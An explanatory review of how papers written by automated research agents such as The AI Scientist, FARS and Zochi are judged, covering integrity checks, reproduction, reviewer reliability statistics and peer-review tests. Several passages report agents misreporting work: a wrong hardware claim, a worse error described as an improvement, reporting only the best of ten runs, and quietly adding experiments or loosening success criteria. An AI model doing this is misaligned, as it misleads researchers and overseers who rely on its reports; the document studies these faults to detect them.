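# Evaluating automated research agents: expert ratings, reproduction from the agent's code, and human and zero-shot baselines

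## What do automated research agents produce, and what is there to judge?

An automated research agent, or research agent, is an AI system that, with little or no human help, takes or chooses a research question, writes and runs experiments, and reports the results, often as a complete scientific paper. It consists of a large language model and a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, a memory and a work process. Most research agents so far work on machine learning, because experiments in that field are computer programs and need no laboratory. Research agents can produce papers much faster than people can read them, and how to judge those papers has become a research subject.

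### The AI Scientist, an early example

The Tokyo start-up Sakana AI announced The AI Scientist in August 2024, together with academics at Oxford and the University of British Columbia. Its language models, which included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are long out of date, but later systems work in much the same order. *The AI Scientist* (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2024) describes a pipeline that starts from a template containing a small working program and a blank conference paper. One such program trains a tiny image-style generator on two-dimensional points. The system then goes through four stages.

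1. **Idea.** The language model proposes research directions, each with an experimental plan and the model's own scores for interestingness, novelty and feasibility. It searches Semantic Scholar, a database of papers, and drops ideas that look too close to existing work.
2. **Code and experiments.** A coding assistant called Aider edits the template and runs the experiment. If the program crashes or times out, Aider gets up to four more attempts. After each experiment it writes notes in the style of a lab journal and plans the next one, for up to five rounds.
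3. **Paper.** Aider fills in the blank paper section by section from the notes and plots, under instructions to use only real results. The system then spends up to 20 rounds looking for references.
4. **Automated review.** A separate program built on GPT-4o reads the text of the finished PDF and completes a review form based on the guidelines of NeurIPS, a leading machine-learning conference. It gives scores, strengths, weaknesses and a verdict of accept or reject.

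A paper cost less than $15, and the team wrote that the system could generate hundreds in a week.

Almost all the published evidence about the quality of these papers came from the automated reviewer. The team discussed one paper at length and commented briefly on nine others it had selected, but it published no independent human review. The following month, the developers of a reproducibility benchmark objected in AI Snake Oil's *Can AI automate computational reproducibility?* that without human review it was unclear whether the papers were any good. The objection was strong because the same team had built both the agent and its reviewer, and because the reviewer saw only the text, so it could not check whether the reported experiments had taken place. Lu and colleagues were fairly open about this, telling readers to check the implementation by hand before trusting a result and not to take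 the scientific content "at face value".

In *Evaluating Sakana's AI Scientist for Autonomous Research*, outside researchers Beel, Kan and Baumgart (2025) installed and ran the system themselves. They noted that its most enthusiastic reviewers had relied on Sakana's own information. In *Towards end-to-end automation of AI research*, the system's developers (Lu, Lu and colleagues, 2026) submitted papers from a later version for blind human review at a workshop.

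*FARS* (Tang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that wrote 166 papers on 67 topics in a single public deployment. In *How Far Are We From True Auto-Research?*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2026) gave short guidelines to three general coding agents instead of using a purpose-built pipeline: Kimi Code (running K2.5), Codex (running GPT-5.4) and Claude Code (running Opus 4.6).

### What a run leaves behind

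A run produces a paper, which is the part people read, and artifacts: the code, logs, result files, data and software environment. FARS keeps all of these in a shared workspace, along with the original proposal and a machine-readable plan of the experiments. These records matter, according to Tang and colleagues, because a program that runs to the end proves little unless an outsider can also work out what it ran, what it measured and whether the results bear on the claim.

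| Part of the run | What it can show | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Paper | What the agent claims, how it argues, whether the text contradicts itself | Whether the experiments took place |
| Plan | What the agent set out to test | Whether it did so |
| Code | Whether the agent built the method it describes, and whether the evaluation fits the claim | Whether this version of the code produced the reported numbers |
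| Logs | What ran, in what order, and what the agent tried and dropped | Whether the experiment was a sensible test |
| Result files | Which values came out and, with good labels, from which run, metric and setting | Whether a bug produced them |
| Data and environment | What went into the experiment, on which hardware and software | Whether the data suit the question |

A manuscript-only review looks only at the paper, while an artifact-aware review also checks it against the agent's other output, such as its code and logs. Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) explain in *The More You Automate, the Less You See* why the difference matters so much for agents. Suppose an agent trains ten versions of a method, evaluates each on the test data and writes up the best. The number in the paper is real, but a reviewer can find out about the other nine versions only from the logs. The logs also show whether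 the agent picked a convenient benchmark or switched metrics halfway through, and the code shows whether the implementation is wrong. Luo and colleagues want journals and conferences to require both logs and code with any paper that an AI system has produced.

However, artifacts are only as reliable as the process that recorded them. If the agent both runs the experiments and keeps the record, it can add an unrequested experiment or loosen the criterion for success and leave little trace. FARS therefore has the scaffold keep the record, give the agent one plan item at a time, and check that the expected output exists.

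Even when a run's files are complete, finding a reported number somewhere in them is weak evidence that it was reported correctly. A run can leave thousands of result entries, and many hold the same value for different quantities. In *Beyond fabrication*, Alfaqeeh, Horani and colleagues (2026) ask for provenance, the link from a reported number to the particular run, metric and setting that produced it. They distinguish two faults that a search for the number alone would confuse: fabrication, which is reporting a result that never existed, and misattribution, which is reporting a real number as the result of the wrong experiment, metric or run.

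### Integrity, validity, novelty and significance

People who call an agent's paper "good" may mean that it has any of four properties. A paper can be strong in some of these properties and weak in others, as in "Adaptive Dual-Scale Denoising", a paper by the AI Scientist about diffusion models, which generate data by removing noise step by step. The agent split the noise-removing network into one branch for overall shape and another for local detail, then tested it on small sets of two-dimensional points, including one set that forms the outline of a dinosaur.

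*Integrity* means that the report matches the work. Lu and colleagues compared the paper's main table with the logs and found that the numbers matched exactly. But the paper also says the experiments ran on V100 graphics processors, when they ran on H100s and the agent had no way of knowing which were used. And it describes a change in an error measure from 0.090 to 0.093 as a "3.3% improvement", although lower is better. An accurate table therefore doesn't show that the rest of a paper is accurate, which is a reason to check integrity claim by claim.

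*Validity* means that the work supports the conclusion. Here the numbers were real, but the explanation for them was doubtful. The local branch was supposed to receive an enlarged version of the input, but the code expanded two coordinates into four and then used only two of them, which undid the enlargement. The team also suspected that the gain came from having two specialised sub-networks, regardless of what input each received.

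In a starker case, some of the same system's ideas for language models let information about upcoming text leak into the model that was supposed to predict it. The resulting scores were excellent, and an agent could report them honestly. *AI for Auto-Research (2026)*, a survey of the field, treats code that runs smoothly but implements the wrong algorithm as a major source of error.

*Novelty* means that nobody has done the work before, regardless of how well the experiment is done. Agents often judge this themselves by searching the literature. Beel and colleagues found that The AI Scientist had marked micro-batching in stochastic gradient descent as novel, although it is a well-established technique.

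*Significance* means that the result matters to someone, and judging it depends on the standard used. A better fit to a two-dimensional, dinosaur-shaped dataset is a modest contribution by NeurIPS standards. The FARS team deliberately uses a different standard, counting a narrow finding or a negative result as a contribution if the work is well motivated and others can verify it. Two graders using different standards can agree on every fact about such a paper and still score it quite differently.

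It makes sense to check whether the report matches the work before asking whether the reported experiment supports its conclusion, because if the report doesn't match, the reported experiment did not happen. Into the Unknown, the 2026 benchmark whose data Alfaqeeh and colleagues re-analyse, follows this order and audits integrity before scientific merit. Passing the integrity audit does not show that the science is sound. Alfaqeeh and colleagues note the same limit in their own checking tool, since a number traced to the recorded files may still come from an unsound experiment.

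Zhang and colleagues limit their own inspection of papers to integrity because they consider it objective. Whether a number matches the results file can be checked, whereas novelty is a matter of judgment. This contrast is sound but slightly overstated, since someone still has to decide which run a sentence refers to. An agent can also mislead readers without writing anything false, by reporting only the best of ten versions. This could be classed as a problem of integrity or of validity, but an evaluation that checks only whether the numbers match will miss it.

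### Three ways to reproduce a result

"The result reproduces" is another phrase that covers several things. Kohler, Zollikofer and colleagues (2026), in *Read the Paper, Write the Code*, use a three-way division:

- running the original code again on the same data, here called *regeneration*;
- writing new code from the information in the paper and applying it to the same data, or *reimplementation*;
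- keeping the data and changing the analysis in ways that a reasonable researcher might have chosen, which tests *robustness*.

The division goes back to *A Framework for Evaluating Reproducibility and Replicability in Economics* (Dreber and Johannesson, 2023), which distinguishes computational, recreate and robustness reproducibility. All three use the original data. Replication is more demanding and tests the claim on new data. In economics, the dataset usually exists before the analysis starts. A machine-learning experiment produces much of its own data as it runs, and training starts from a random point, so even a faithful rerun may give a slightly different number. Whoever runs the check has to say in advance how much difference is acceptable.

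Regeneration would not expose the leak in the language model, because the leak is in the code and the same excellent score would come back. Reimplementation probably would. A paper is unlikely to mention a leak that its author never noticed, so the new code would lack it and the score would drop. Sakana AI's practice of storing every file that the system executed is sensible, but for the same reason it helps only with regeneration. It does not address wrong implementations, which the company lists among the system's flaws.

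Failures are harder to interpret. When regeneration fails, the agent may have made the number up, or a software package may be missing. When reimplementation fails, the original may be wrong, the paper may have left out a detail, or the new code may contain a mistake. Kohler and colleagues add a separate step to their procedure that traces each mismatch to its source. Robustness checks also have a weakness, since someone must decide which alternatives are reasonable.

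### Who judges, and against what

Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, sort existing evaluations by task and by judge.

In *verifier-scored tasks*, the agent tries to improve a fixed measure, such as the speed of a training run, and a program computes the score. This scoring is objective, repeatable and inexpensive. However, it cannot show whether an agent would pick a worthwhile question, or notice that an approach has failed and start over, because the task's designers have already made the important choices.

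*Blind peer review* puts an agent's paper through the same process as human papers, so it can handle open-ended work. Reviewers have only a few hours and often no special knowledge of the question, so they may not be able to tell whether a finding is correct. A developer can also submit many cheaply produced papers and announce only the one that was accepted.

*In-depth grading by informed experts* means that people who know the exact question well grade the agent's paper. Kirgis and colleagues do this with shadow evaluations, in which an agent works on the question of an unpublished paper and that paper's authors grade the result. Such graders can tell real progress from the appearance of it, but they are few and slow. They also know a machine wrote the paper, and they may prefer their own way of answering the question.

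Kirgis and colleagues regard these methods as complementary, which seems right, since each is weak where another is strong. Somewhat awkwardly, though, they class some evaluations by an LLM judge, a language model that scores another system's output, as automatically verifiable tasks. When an LLM judge fills in a human reviewer's form and gives a manuscript 6 out of 10 for soundness, the score is a matter of opinion, unlike a measurement of training speed, so this kind of evaluation belongs closer to human review.

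Scores need a baseline for comparison, whoever does the judging. A *human baseline* is the score of human researchers on the same or a comparable task under stated conditions, such as the hours, computing power and tools available to them. A *zero-shot baseline* is the output of the same model from a single prompt, with no examples, tools, experiments or revision. Comparing the agent's score with this baseline indicates how much of it comes from the scaffold and the experiments. A model that has run no experiments has no results of its own to report, so if reviewers rate its paper as highly as the agent's, their ratings do not reflect the experimental work.

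## How do experts rate a research paper, and how reliable are their scores?

Researchers who want human experts to judge an agent's paper often use a review form from a machine-learning conference. The NeurIPS and ICLR forms are the most common. Reviewers already know these forms and have used them to score thousands of human-written papers, so researchers can compare the agent's score with those.

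### The scales and their anchors

Under NeurIPS's *2025 Reviewer Guidelines*, a reviewer summarises the paper, lists its strengths and weaknesses, and gives six scores. Four of these rate quality, clarity, significance and originality from 1 (poor) to 4 (excellent). Quality means technical soundness, including whether the evidence supports the claims. Clarity means how well the paper is written, and the clearest papers give an expert enough information to reproduce the results. Significance depends on whether other people are likely to use the work or build on it. Originality means new insight, which can come from a new evaluation of existing methods.

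The overall score runs from 1 to 6. Each level has an anchor, a short description of the kind of paper that deserves it.

| Overall score | Label | Anchor, shortened |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | Strong accept | Technically flawless, groundbreaking for at least one area of AI, exceptionally strong evaluation |
| 5 | Accept | Technically solid, high impact on a sub-area or moderate-to-high impact more widely, good evaluation |
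| 4 | Borderline accept | Technically solid, and the reasons to accept outweigh the reasons to reject |
| 3 | Borderline reject | Technically solid, but the reasons to reject, such as a limited evaluation, weigh more |
| 2 | Reject | For instance, technical flaws, weak evaluation or inadequate reproducibility |
| 1 | Strong reject | For instance, well-known results or unaddressed ethical problems |

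Even a borderline reject is supposed to be technically solid, so a reviewer who notices that a paper's results are invented shouldn't give it more than a 2.

The last number is the reviewer's confidence, from 1 (an educated guess) to 5 (the reviewer is certain, knows the related work, and checked the details carefully). A 3 means the reviewer may have misunderstood parts of the paper. Kirgis and colleagues used the same six headings and ranges for their shadow evaluations.

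ICLR's overall scale had six levels until 2025, which *Do LLMs Favor LLMs?* (2026) lists: 1 (strong reject), 3 (reject), 5 (just below the acceptance threshold), 6 (just above it), 8 (good paper, accept) and 10 (accept and highlight). When these scores are averaged, the step from 5 to 6 counts half as much as any other, even though it is the one that crosses the acceptance threshold.

The conference has since changed the scale twice. Reviewers for 2026 chose from 0, 2, 4, 6, 8 and 10, and reviewers for 2027 had only four levels. A claim that an agent's paper "got a 6 at ICLR" therefore needs to include the year. The number of levels also affects how well scores separate papers. *An ICLR Acceptance Says Less Than It Used To* (Arbuzov, Bei and Mosbacker, 2026) simulated the 2027 conference, with three reviews for most papers. About 21% of the simulated papers had an average score exactly at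 the acceptance cutoff, so chance had to decide which of them were accepted.

Studies of AI research assistants often replace the long conference review form with a single score for how useful or how good the output is. In *Generating Interesting Scientific Ideas using Knowledge Graphs and LLMs* (2024), 110 research group leaders rated 4,451 AI-generated ideas from 1 (not interesting) to 5 (very interesting). Each leader rated about 40 ideas on average, which would be impractical with a conference form. However, a single score is hard to interpret. Usefulness in particular depends on the person, since a literature summary that saves a newcomer a week may be of no use to a specialist.

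### What an overall score mixes together

The NeurIPS anchors combine soundness, impact, evaluation, reproducibility, resources and ethics, which don't form a single dimension. A paper with technical flaws is an example of a 2, while a paper with well-known results is an example of a 1, however careful the work is.

Reviewers who agree about a paper's strengths and weaknesses can still score it differently because they weight the criteria differently. The NeurIPS (2026) *Reviewing Guidelines* give the example of a proof that a linear classifier, which separates data with a straight boundary, cannot reproduce a curved one. The proof could be rigorous and clearly written, and the fact is important, but readers already know it. A reviewer who averages the four criteria would score this paper rather generously, while one who requires originality would reject it.

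ICLR's score anchors also refer to the acceptance threshold, which varies by venue. The workshop to which Lu and colleagues submitted their agent's papers accepted 70% of submissions, while the main ICLR conference accepted 32% that year. A score just above the threshold is therefore weaker evidence of quality at the workshop than at the conference.

Overall scores also cluster around the acceptance cutoff. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (2026), an analysis of 75,859 reviews for ICLR 2026, ranks papers by mean score and accepts enough of the top ones to match the real acceptance rate. Under this rule, about 30% of decisions would flip if one randomly chosen reviewer changed their score by one level.

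A research agent's paper can be strong in one property and weak in another, so it is better to report scores for each criterion separately. Reviewers may also agree more on some criteria than on others. *Certification under Cheap Generation* (Bichler and Gopal, 2026) cites a pilot in which reviewers scored manuscripts separately for quality and impact, and the quality scores were more consistent. This fits the earlier distinction between validity, which reviewers can partly check, and significance, which depends on their standards.

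### How to measure agreement

Suppose three reviewers give a paper 3, 5 and 6. How serious their disagreement is depends on how much average scores usually differ between papers. If most papers average between 4 and 5, we learn very little from these three scores about how the paper compares with others.

The *intraclass correlation* expresses this as the share of the variation in scores that comes from differences between papers:

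ICC = between-paper variance ÷ (between-paper variance + within-paper variance)

An intraclass correlation coefficient (ICC) of 1 means that reviewers of the same paper always agree, and an ICC of 0 means that a score carries no information about which paper the reviewer read. In its simplest form, the ICC is also the expected correlation between two reviewers' scores for the same paper, so it measures the reliability of a single reviewer. Some versions ignore consistent harshness in a reviewer, while others count it as disagreement, so researchers should name the version they used.

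For ICLR 2023, Arbuzov and colleagues report a variance of 2.27 among ratings of the same paper and 0.73 between papers, which gives an ICC of 0.24. In 2025 the variances were 2.05 and 0.49, and the ICC was 0.19. Reviewers of the same paper disagreed slightly less in 2025, but the ICC fell because different papers' ratings had moved closer together, with fewer clear accepts and six ratings in ten at 5 or 6. The team's own model, which estimates the opinions behind the rounded ratings, gives somewhat higher correlations of 0.27 in 2023, 0.22 in 2025 and 0.19 in 2027.

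*Krippendorff's alpha* starts from disagreement instead:

alpha = 1 − (observed disagreement ÷ disagreement expected by chance)

For numerical scores, the observed disagreement is the average squared difference between two ratings of the same paper. The expected disagreement is the average squared difference between any two ratings in the pool, regardless of paper. Alpha is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement no better than chance, and negative for agreement worse than chance. It works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, which is useful when each paper has different reviewers.

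For example, suppose two raters score three papers, giving them 2 and 3, 4 and 4, and 6 and 5. The squared differences are 1, 0 and 1, so the observed disagreement is 0.67. The expected disagreement across all six ratings is 4, so alpha is 0.83, which most people would call good. If the same raters score three middling papers and differ by the same amounts, giving them 3 and 4, 4 and 4, and 4 and 3, the observed disagreement is still 0.67, but the expected disagreement drops to 0.53 and alpha falls to −0.25.

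If an agent writes twenty papers of about the same quality, alpha will be low even with careful raters. Adding a few excellent human papers to the pool would raise alpha without making the raters any better at telling the agent's papers apart. A study should therefore report agreement within the agent's papers as well as across the whole set, along with the spread of scores.

Scores from confident reviewers are somewhat more reliable. For 2023, the model's correlation between two ICLR reviewers' scores was about 0.27 if both had put their confidence at 4 or 5, and 0.20 if they had not. By 2025 the figures were about 0.20 and 0.16, so confident pairs agreed only about as well as unconfident pairs had two years earlier.

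### The NeurIPS two-committee experiments

Agreement statistics describe scores, but authors and AI developers usually announce the accept-or-reject decision. NeurIPS has twice tested how much that decision depends on which reviewers a paper gets.

The first test was in 2014, when program chairs Cortes and Lawrence picked about 170 of the 1,678 submissions and sent each one to two separate committees (*Inconsistency in Conference Peer Review*, 2021). The 2021 program chairs repeated the experiment at a conference more than five times as large. *Has the Machine Learning Review Process Become More Arbitrary* (Beygelzimer, Dauphin and colleagues, 2023) reports the results for 882 duplicated papers, whose reviewers did not know about the experiment.

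| | 2014 | 2021 |
|---|---|---|
| Duplicated papers in the analysis | 166 | 882 |
| Papers on which the committees made different decisions | 25.9% | 23.0% |
| The same, if both had decided at random | 37.5% | 35.1% |
| Accepted papers that the other committee rejected | 49.5% | 50.6% |
| Rejected papers that the other committee accepted | 17.5% | 14.9% |

The 23% and the 50.6% describe the same disagreements. The 23% is lower because its denominator includes the papers that both committees rejected, which are most of the submissions. The 50.6% is the relevant figure when a conference has accepted an agent's paper, because it means that about half of the accepted papers would have been rejected if the review were rerun. The 23% also slightly understates disagreement, because the 882 papers include 118 that their authors withdrew after seeing the reviews, and these count as agreement. Without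 them, the figure is 26.6%.

Many of the disagreements, however, were about close calls. Committee chairs had marked some decisions as ones that could go either way, and if these count as agreement, the committees differed on only 16.0% of papers. But on 24 papers, each committee was unanimous and the two reached opposite conclusions. The committees agreed least about which papers were best. One chose 29 papers for oral or spotlight presentations and the other chose 25, and only three papers were on both lists.

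Papers rejected by one committee had a 14.9% chance of acceptance by the other, which matters when an agent can easily write many papers. If an agent wrote ten papers and each had that chance, the probability of at least one acceptance would be about 80%. That is too high for very bad papers, because the 14.9% average includes near misses. Even so, a developer has to disclose the number of submissions, because each additional one raises the chance that at least one is accepted.

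Discussion can raise agreement between reviewers without making their scores more reliable. At ICLR 2025, among papers that weren't withdrawn, the correlation between two reviews of the same paper rose from 0.15 to 0.33 during rebuttal and discussion. But discussion did little to bring separate groups of reviewers closer together at NeurIPS 2021, where two committees' mean scores for the same papers correlated at 0.575 before discussion and 0.586 after. Arbuzov and colleagues replayed the ICLR score changes in a simulation that added no new information about the papers. Reviewers agreed more, but the share of selected papers that belonged in the top 32% fell from 61.3% to 57.7%. The simulation doesn't show that discussion is harmful, because real rebuttals can contain new information. Still, higher agreement after discussion isn't evidence of better judgment, so a study of agents' papers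 should publish the scores raters gave before conferring.

### How many raters, and how many papers?

Averaging several raters reduces the noise. The Spearman-Brown formula gives the reliability of the average of *k* raters when a single rater has reliability *r*:

reliability of the average = *kr* ÷ (1 + (*k* − 1)*r*)

With *r* = 0.5 and three raters, the formula gives 1.5 ÷ 2, or 0.75. That is good reliability, but 0.5 is optimistic for conference reviewing. With the 0.19 that Arbuzov and colleagues estimate for ICLR 2027, the average of three raters has a reliability of only 0.41, and reaching 0.75 would take 13 raters. The formula can also be solved for the reliability of a single reviewer. If the 0.575 from NeurIPS 2021 is the reliability of an average over three or four reviewers, a single reviewer had a reliability of roughly 0.25 to 0.31, which is close to the ICLR estimate for 2023.

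The formula assumes that the raters' errors are independent. If fluent prose impresses all of them, averaging leaves that error in place.

Comparing two groups of papers, such as an agent's and a group of human researchers', is a different problem. Suppose the papers' mean scores have a standard deviation of 1.2 within each group and the real difference between the groups is half a point. The usual requirements are 80% power, meaning that the study would detect a real difference of this size four times in five, and a two-sided test at the 5% level. The number of papers per group is then approximately:

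n = 2 × (1.96 + 0.84)² × 1.2² ÷ 0.5² ≈ 91

Detecting a difference of half a point takes about 91 papers in each group. A quarter of a point takes about 362, and a full point takes only 23. Few studies of agents have human ratings for 91 papers in each group, so "no significant difference from human papers" will often mean that the study was too small to find one.

Using more raters per paper reduces the number of papers the study needs but increases the total number of reviews. If a single rater has reliability 0.5 and the standard deviation of 1.2 refers to averages over three raters, individual scores have a standard deviation of about 1.47. With one rater per paper, the study would need 136 papers per group, or 272 reviews in all. With three raters, it would need 91 papers per group, or 546 reviews in all. Extra papers are therefore a better use of reviewers' time for comparing groups,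 provided papers are easy to produce. Deciding whether one particular paper is good requires extra raters.

Three reviews of one paper are not three independent observations. At a reliability of 0.5, 90 reviews of 30 papers, three per paper, give only as much information about a group's average as 45 reviews of 45 different papers.

The spread of real scores can be larger than 1.2. In *Can LLMs Generate Novel Research Ideas?* (Si, Yang and Hashimoto, 2024), experts rated ideas rather than papers, and their scores had standard deviations of about 1.8 on a scale up to 10. The mean novelty scores were 5.64 for AI ideas and 4.84 for human ones. Detecting a gap of 0.8 with that spread takes about 80 independent scores per group, and the study had 109 for the AI ideas.

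### Who rates, and what they know

A study with high statistical power can still give misleading scores if its raters lack the right expertise or react to something other than the research. The graders in the shadow evaluations had spent months on the question. Volunteer PhD researchers, assigned at random, rated the papers from Agent Laboratory, a research-agent system from 2025. Conference reviewers fall between these two groups in expertise, though they vary a lot.

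Some conference reviews may now be written by AI, so it is also uncertain how far conference scores reflect the judgment of human experts. ICLR (2026) received 76,139 reviews from 18,054 reviewers, too many for people to vet by hand. It ran two detectors of AI-written text on all of them and alerted the area chairs, who oversee the reviewing of each paper, to reviews that both detectors had flagged as entirely machine-written.

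**Blinding.** NeurIPS and ICLR hide authors' names, but an evaluation of agents must also decide whether to tell reviewers that a machine wrote the paper. In the evaluation by Lu and colleagues, reviewers of the 43 workshop papers knew that some were AI-generated but not which ones. Three were. This compromise is fairer than full disclosure and more honest than saying nothing, although it may make reviewers suspicious of human papers too. Raters who know a paper's origin could be too harsh or too easily impressed, and it would take a blinded comparison to find out which.

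Removing the author's name does little if the prose reveals the author. Polished prose can also raise scores directly. Bichler and Gopal cite an experiment in which economists rated working papers higher after language editing and were more willing to recommend them for a conference. They add that editing can make a contribution easier to see, so the higher scores may not reflect style alone. An evaluator can put all papers through the same template and language edit before the raters see them. This erases real differences in clarity, which is on the rating form, so raters need to score clarity separately, using the unedited version. It also makes sense to ask raters at the end which papers they think a machine wrote, because accurate guesses would mean the blinding failed.

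The agent and human papers should cover the same topics, and preferably the same raters should score both. Otherwise, a difference in scores may reflect the subfields or how strict the reviewers are. Shadow evaluations match the two groups most closely.

Evaluators need to set the criteria before anyone sees the papers, because someone who chose between standards after reading them could get almost any result. NeurIPS now has authors choose a contribution type when they submit, and neither authors nor reviewers can change it later. The type matters for agents because they often end up with negative results. At NeurIPS, a "negative results" paper has to meet a high bar for significance and originality, and its finding has to contradict a widely held belief. FARS counts a well-motivated negative result as a contribution even if it isn't surprising.

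Raters' standards can also change during a study. *Scientific judgment drifts over time in AI ideation* (2025) describes a two-wave study in which the same scientists rated one control idea both times. Repeating an item like this lets researchers distinguish a change in the raters from a change in the material, and it requires only one extra rating per person. It would be a sensible precaution when comparing this year's agent with last year's.

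Ordinary conference review is close to a review of the manuscript alone. The NeurIPS (2026) *Main Track Handbook* has authors submit code in a separate file, and the 2025 NeurIPS guidelines told reviewers that they did not have to read supplementary material. ICLR (2025) also makes reading it optional, but recommends that reviewers check it before asking the authors a question. A reviewer who gives a high overall score partly for reproducibility may therefore be relying on the paper's own description.

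Bichler and Gopal report a test, from a journal founded by AI agents, of what referees can detect from a paper's text alone. The referees flagged 11 of 16 flawed drafts, but they also flagged 10 of the 16 corrected versions. The sample is small, but the referees could barely tell the flawed drafts from the corrected ones.

Giving raters the artifacts helps them judge integrity and validity, but each paper then takes many more hours to review. It can also unblind them, since an agent's logs look nothing like a human's. To address this, evaluators can first collect blinded scores for the manuscript, then let the same raters revise them after opening the artifacts, and keep both sets of scores.

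### A survey of 6,749 scientists

The largest study of expert ratings of AI research output covers hypotheses rather than papers, but it illustrates several of these choices. In *Thousands of scientists find AI rarely says no in science*, Bao, Wu and colleagues (2026) invited the scientists who wrote 121,640 preprints in biology, medicine, chemistry and social science to rate AI-generated ideas derived from their own papers.

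A language model, o3-mini, extracted the central puzzle, the background and the authors' own hypotheses from each preprint. The team discarded any puzzle or background that gave away the authors' answer, then had 26 language models propose hypotheses from what was left. After passing a test on the rating criteria, each scientist scored five of these hypotheses from 1 to 9 for novelty, feasibility, probability of being true and willingness to pursue the idea. Of the 6,749 scientists who took part, 5,259 provided usable answers, for a total of 25,139 sets of four ratings. The team excluded careless responses, such as those with identical scores throughout that were submitted in under two minutes.

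Bao and colleagues chose authors to rate the AI hypotheses because authors know the puzzle best. The scientists rated hypotheses closer to their own as more feasible and probable but less novel, and were more willing to pursue them. Each extra point of rated probability was associated with a 0.31-point increase in willingness, compared with 0.12 for each extra point of rated novelty.

This preference may not be a bias, since a scientist's reasons for choosing a hypothesis presumably also apply to similar ones. But it lends some support to the worry that graders in shadow evaluations favour their own approach.

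Bao and colleagues measured scientists' seniority by citations and found that senior scientists were less willing to pursue the AI hypotheses. Seniority was not associated with their ratings for novelty, feasibility or probability. This is a fairly strong argument for asking raters about specific properties, and for treating a single broad score, such as "would you use this?", with caution.

The respondents all knew that the hypotheses came from AI, and they did not rate human hypotheses alongside them. The survey therefore can't show whether experts prefer human ideas, or how much the AI label affected the scores. Comparisons within the survey are more reliable. Participation was low, at about one scientist for every 18 preprints, though Bao and colleagues found no sign that respondents differed from non-respondents in observable characteristics.

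The team also tested whether automated evaluators could stand in for the scientists by giving the same criteria to three models from 2025, Gemini 2.5 Flash, DeepSeek R1 and OpenAI's o4-mini Deep Research. No model's scores had a correlation above 0.35 with the experts' scores on any property. The models rated nearly everything in the upper middle of the scale, while the experts were often harsh. When a scientist had given two hypotheses different novelty scores, the LLM judges gave the higher score to the one the scientist had rated more novel about half the time. Simpler measures, such as how far the wording departs from the source text, did no better.

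A correlation of 0.35 is weak, but human experts don't agree very well either. Across 26,731 conference submissions, Bao and colleagues found that two independent reviewers preferred the same paper in a pair only 61% of the time. Noise in the experts' ratings also limits how well any judge can predict them. If one scientist's rating of a hypothesis is about as reliable as one ICLR review (0.2 to 0.3), a perfect judge of the consensus would correlate with that rating at only about 0.45 to 0.55. This ceiling is a guess, because nobody has measured how reliable ratings of these hypotheses are.

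The models scored AI-generated hypotheses as more novel than the scientists' own (6.67 to 4.36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash), and the noise does not explain this gap. Bao and colleagues had no expert ratings of the human hypotheses, so they could not check whether experts would see the same gap. If it reflects a bias toward AI-generated hypotheses, it is large enough to be a serious problem in a judge of AI research.

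## What have human experts concluded about papers written by agents?

A few papers written by research agents have passed blind peer review, but someone had usually selected those papers from a larger set. When experts have read an agent's whole output, they have rejected most of it.

### Three tests by peer review

*The AI Scientist-v2* (2025) presents three manuscripts that a later version of Sakana AI's system wrote for an ICLR 2025 workshop called "I Can't Believe It's Not Better", which welcomes negative results. One described a failed attempt to improve how neural networks generalise. Reviewers gave it 6, 7 and 6, which put it in the top 45% of submissions. The other two, on mislabelled training data and on detecting crop pests, fell short of acceptance. The team had agreed beforehand to withdraw all three whatever the outcome, but the organisers said they would very likely have accepted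 the one on generalisation.

The agent's one acceptance from three submissions is a modest success, because the workshop accepted 70% of submissions. Three average submissions would have had a 97% chance of at least one acceptance, and the most likely number of acceptances would have been two. The agent's result is a little below average, although three average papers would do as badly about one time in five. Lu and colleagues also reviewed the manuscripts themselves and concluded that one met the workshop's standard and none met the standard of the main ICLR conference.

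Zochi, a research agent from the company Intology, passed a much more selective review. Intology announced in May 2025, in *zochi publishes a paper*, that the main conference of ACL, the leading venue for research on language processing, had accepted a paper by Zochi on getting language models to break their own safety rules. The proceedings of ACL (2025) record 1,700 main-conference acceptances out of more than 8,300 submissions, or about one in five. The senior reviewer gave Zochi's paper a final score of 4, which Intology places in the top 8.2% of submissions.

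People did more of the work than the announcement's word "independently" implies. They supplied the research area, made the figures, formatted citations and fixed writing errors. They also verified all the results and code before submission and wrote the replies to the reviewers. The verification probably matters most, because wrong code and misreported numbers are the faults reviewers are least likely to notice from the manuscript alone. An earlier version had also been through review at an ICLR workshop. The acceptance is good evidence that Zochi could produce the core of a publishable paper, but weaker evidence about what it would have submitted without human checks.

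*Exploring the use of AI authors and reviewers at Agents4Science* (Bianchi, Queen and colleagues, 2025) describes the third test, an online conference in October 2025 that required an AI system as first author. It received 315 submissions, 253 of them complete. Three LLM judges scored each complete paper from 1 to 6, and the 79 that averaged at least 4 each went to a human expert, who did not see the machine reviews. The organisers accepted 48 papers, or 19% of the complete submissions. Human experts never read the 174 papers that averaged below 4, so the acceptance rate doesn't reflect their judgement of the work as a whole.

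Some experts were impressed. An economics professor called a paper on simulated job markets "really interesting" and its results "well supported". Other reviewers judged some papers to be technically correct but lacking in creativity.

The conference also had authors state how much of the work AI had done at four stages, from hypothesis to writing. Papers in which AI did at least 95% of every stage made up 23.3% of complete submissions but only 14.9% of accepted papers. Roughly 7 of 59 such papers were accepted (12%), compared with 41 of the other 194 (21%). Bianchi and colleagues take this as a sign that better papers had more human involvement. They may be right, but a gap of this size would arise by chance about one time in nine, and LLM judges had screened the submissions first. Papers in which AI did most of the work at every stage made up similar shares of submitted papers (56.7%) and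 accepted ones (55.3%).

### The missing denominator

An acceptance means little until we know how many papers the developer submitted. Suppose each of an agent's papers has the same chance *p* of acceptance and the decisions are independent. If the developer submits *k* papers, the probability of at least one acceptance is

1 − (1 − *p*)^*k*

With *p* = 0.2 and *k* = 3, the chance of at least one success is 1 − 0.8³, or 49%. The developer would therefore have about an even chance of having a success to announce, even if the agent's papers usually fail.

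| Chance per paper | 1 submission | 3 submissions | 10 submissions | 20 submissions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 5% | 14% | 40% | 64% |
| 20% | 20% | 49% | 89% | 99% |
| 70% | 70% | 97% | over 99% | over 99% |

The formula overstates the chance somewhat if an agent's papers share the same weaknesses, because they will then tend to fail together.

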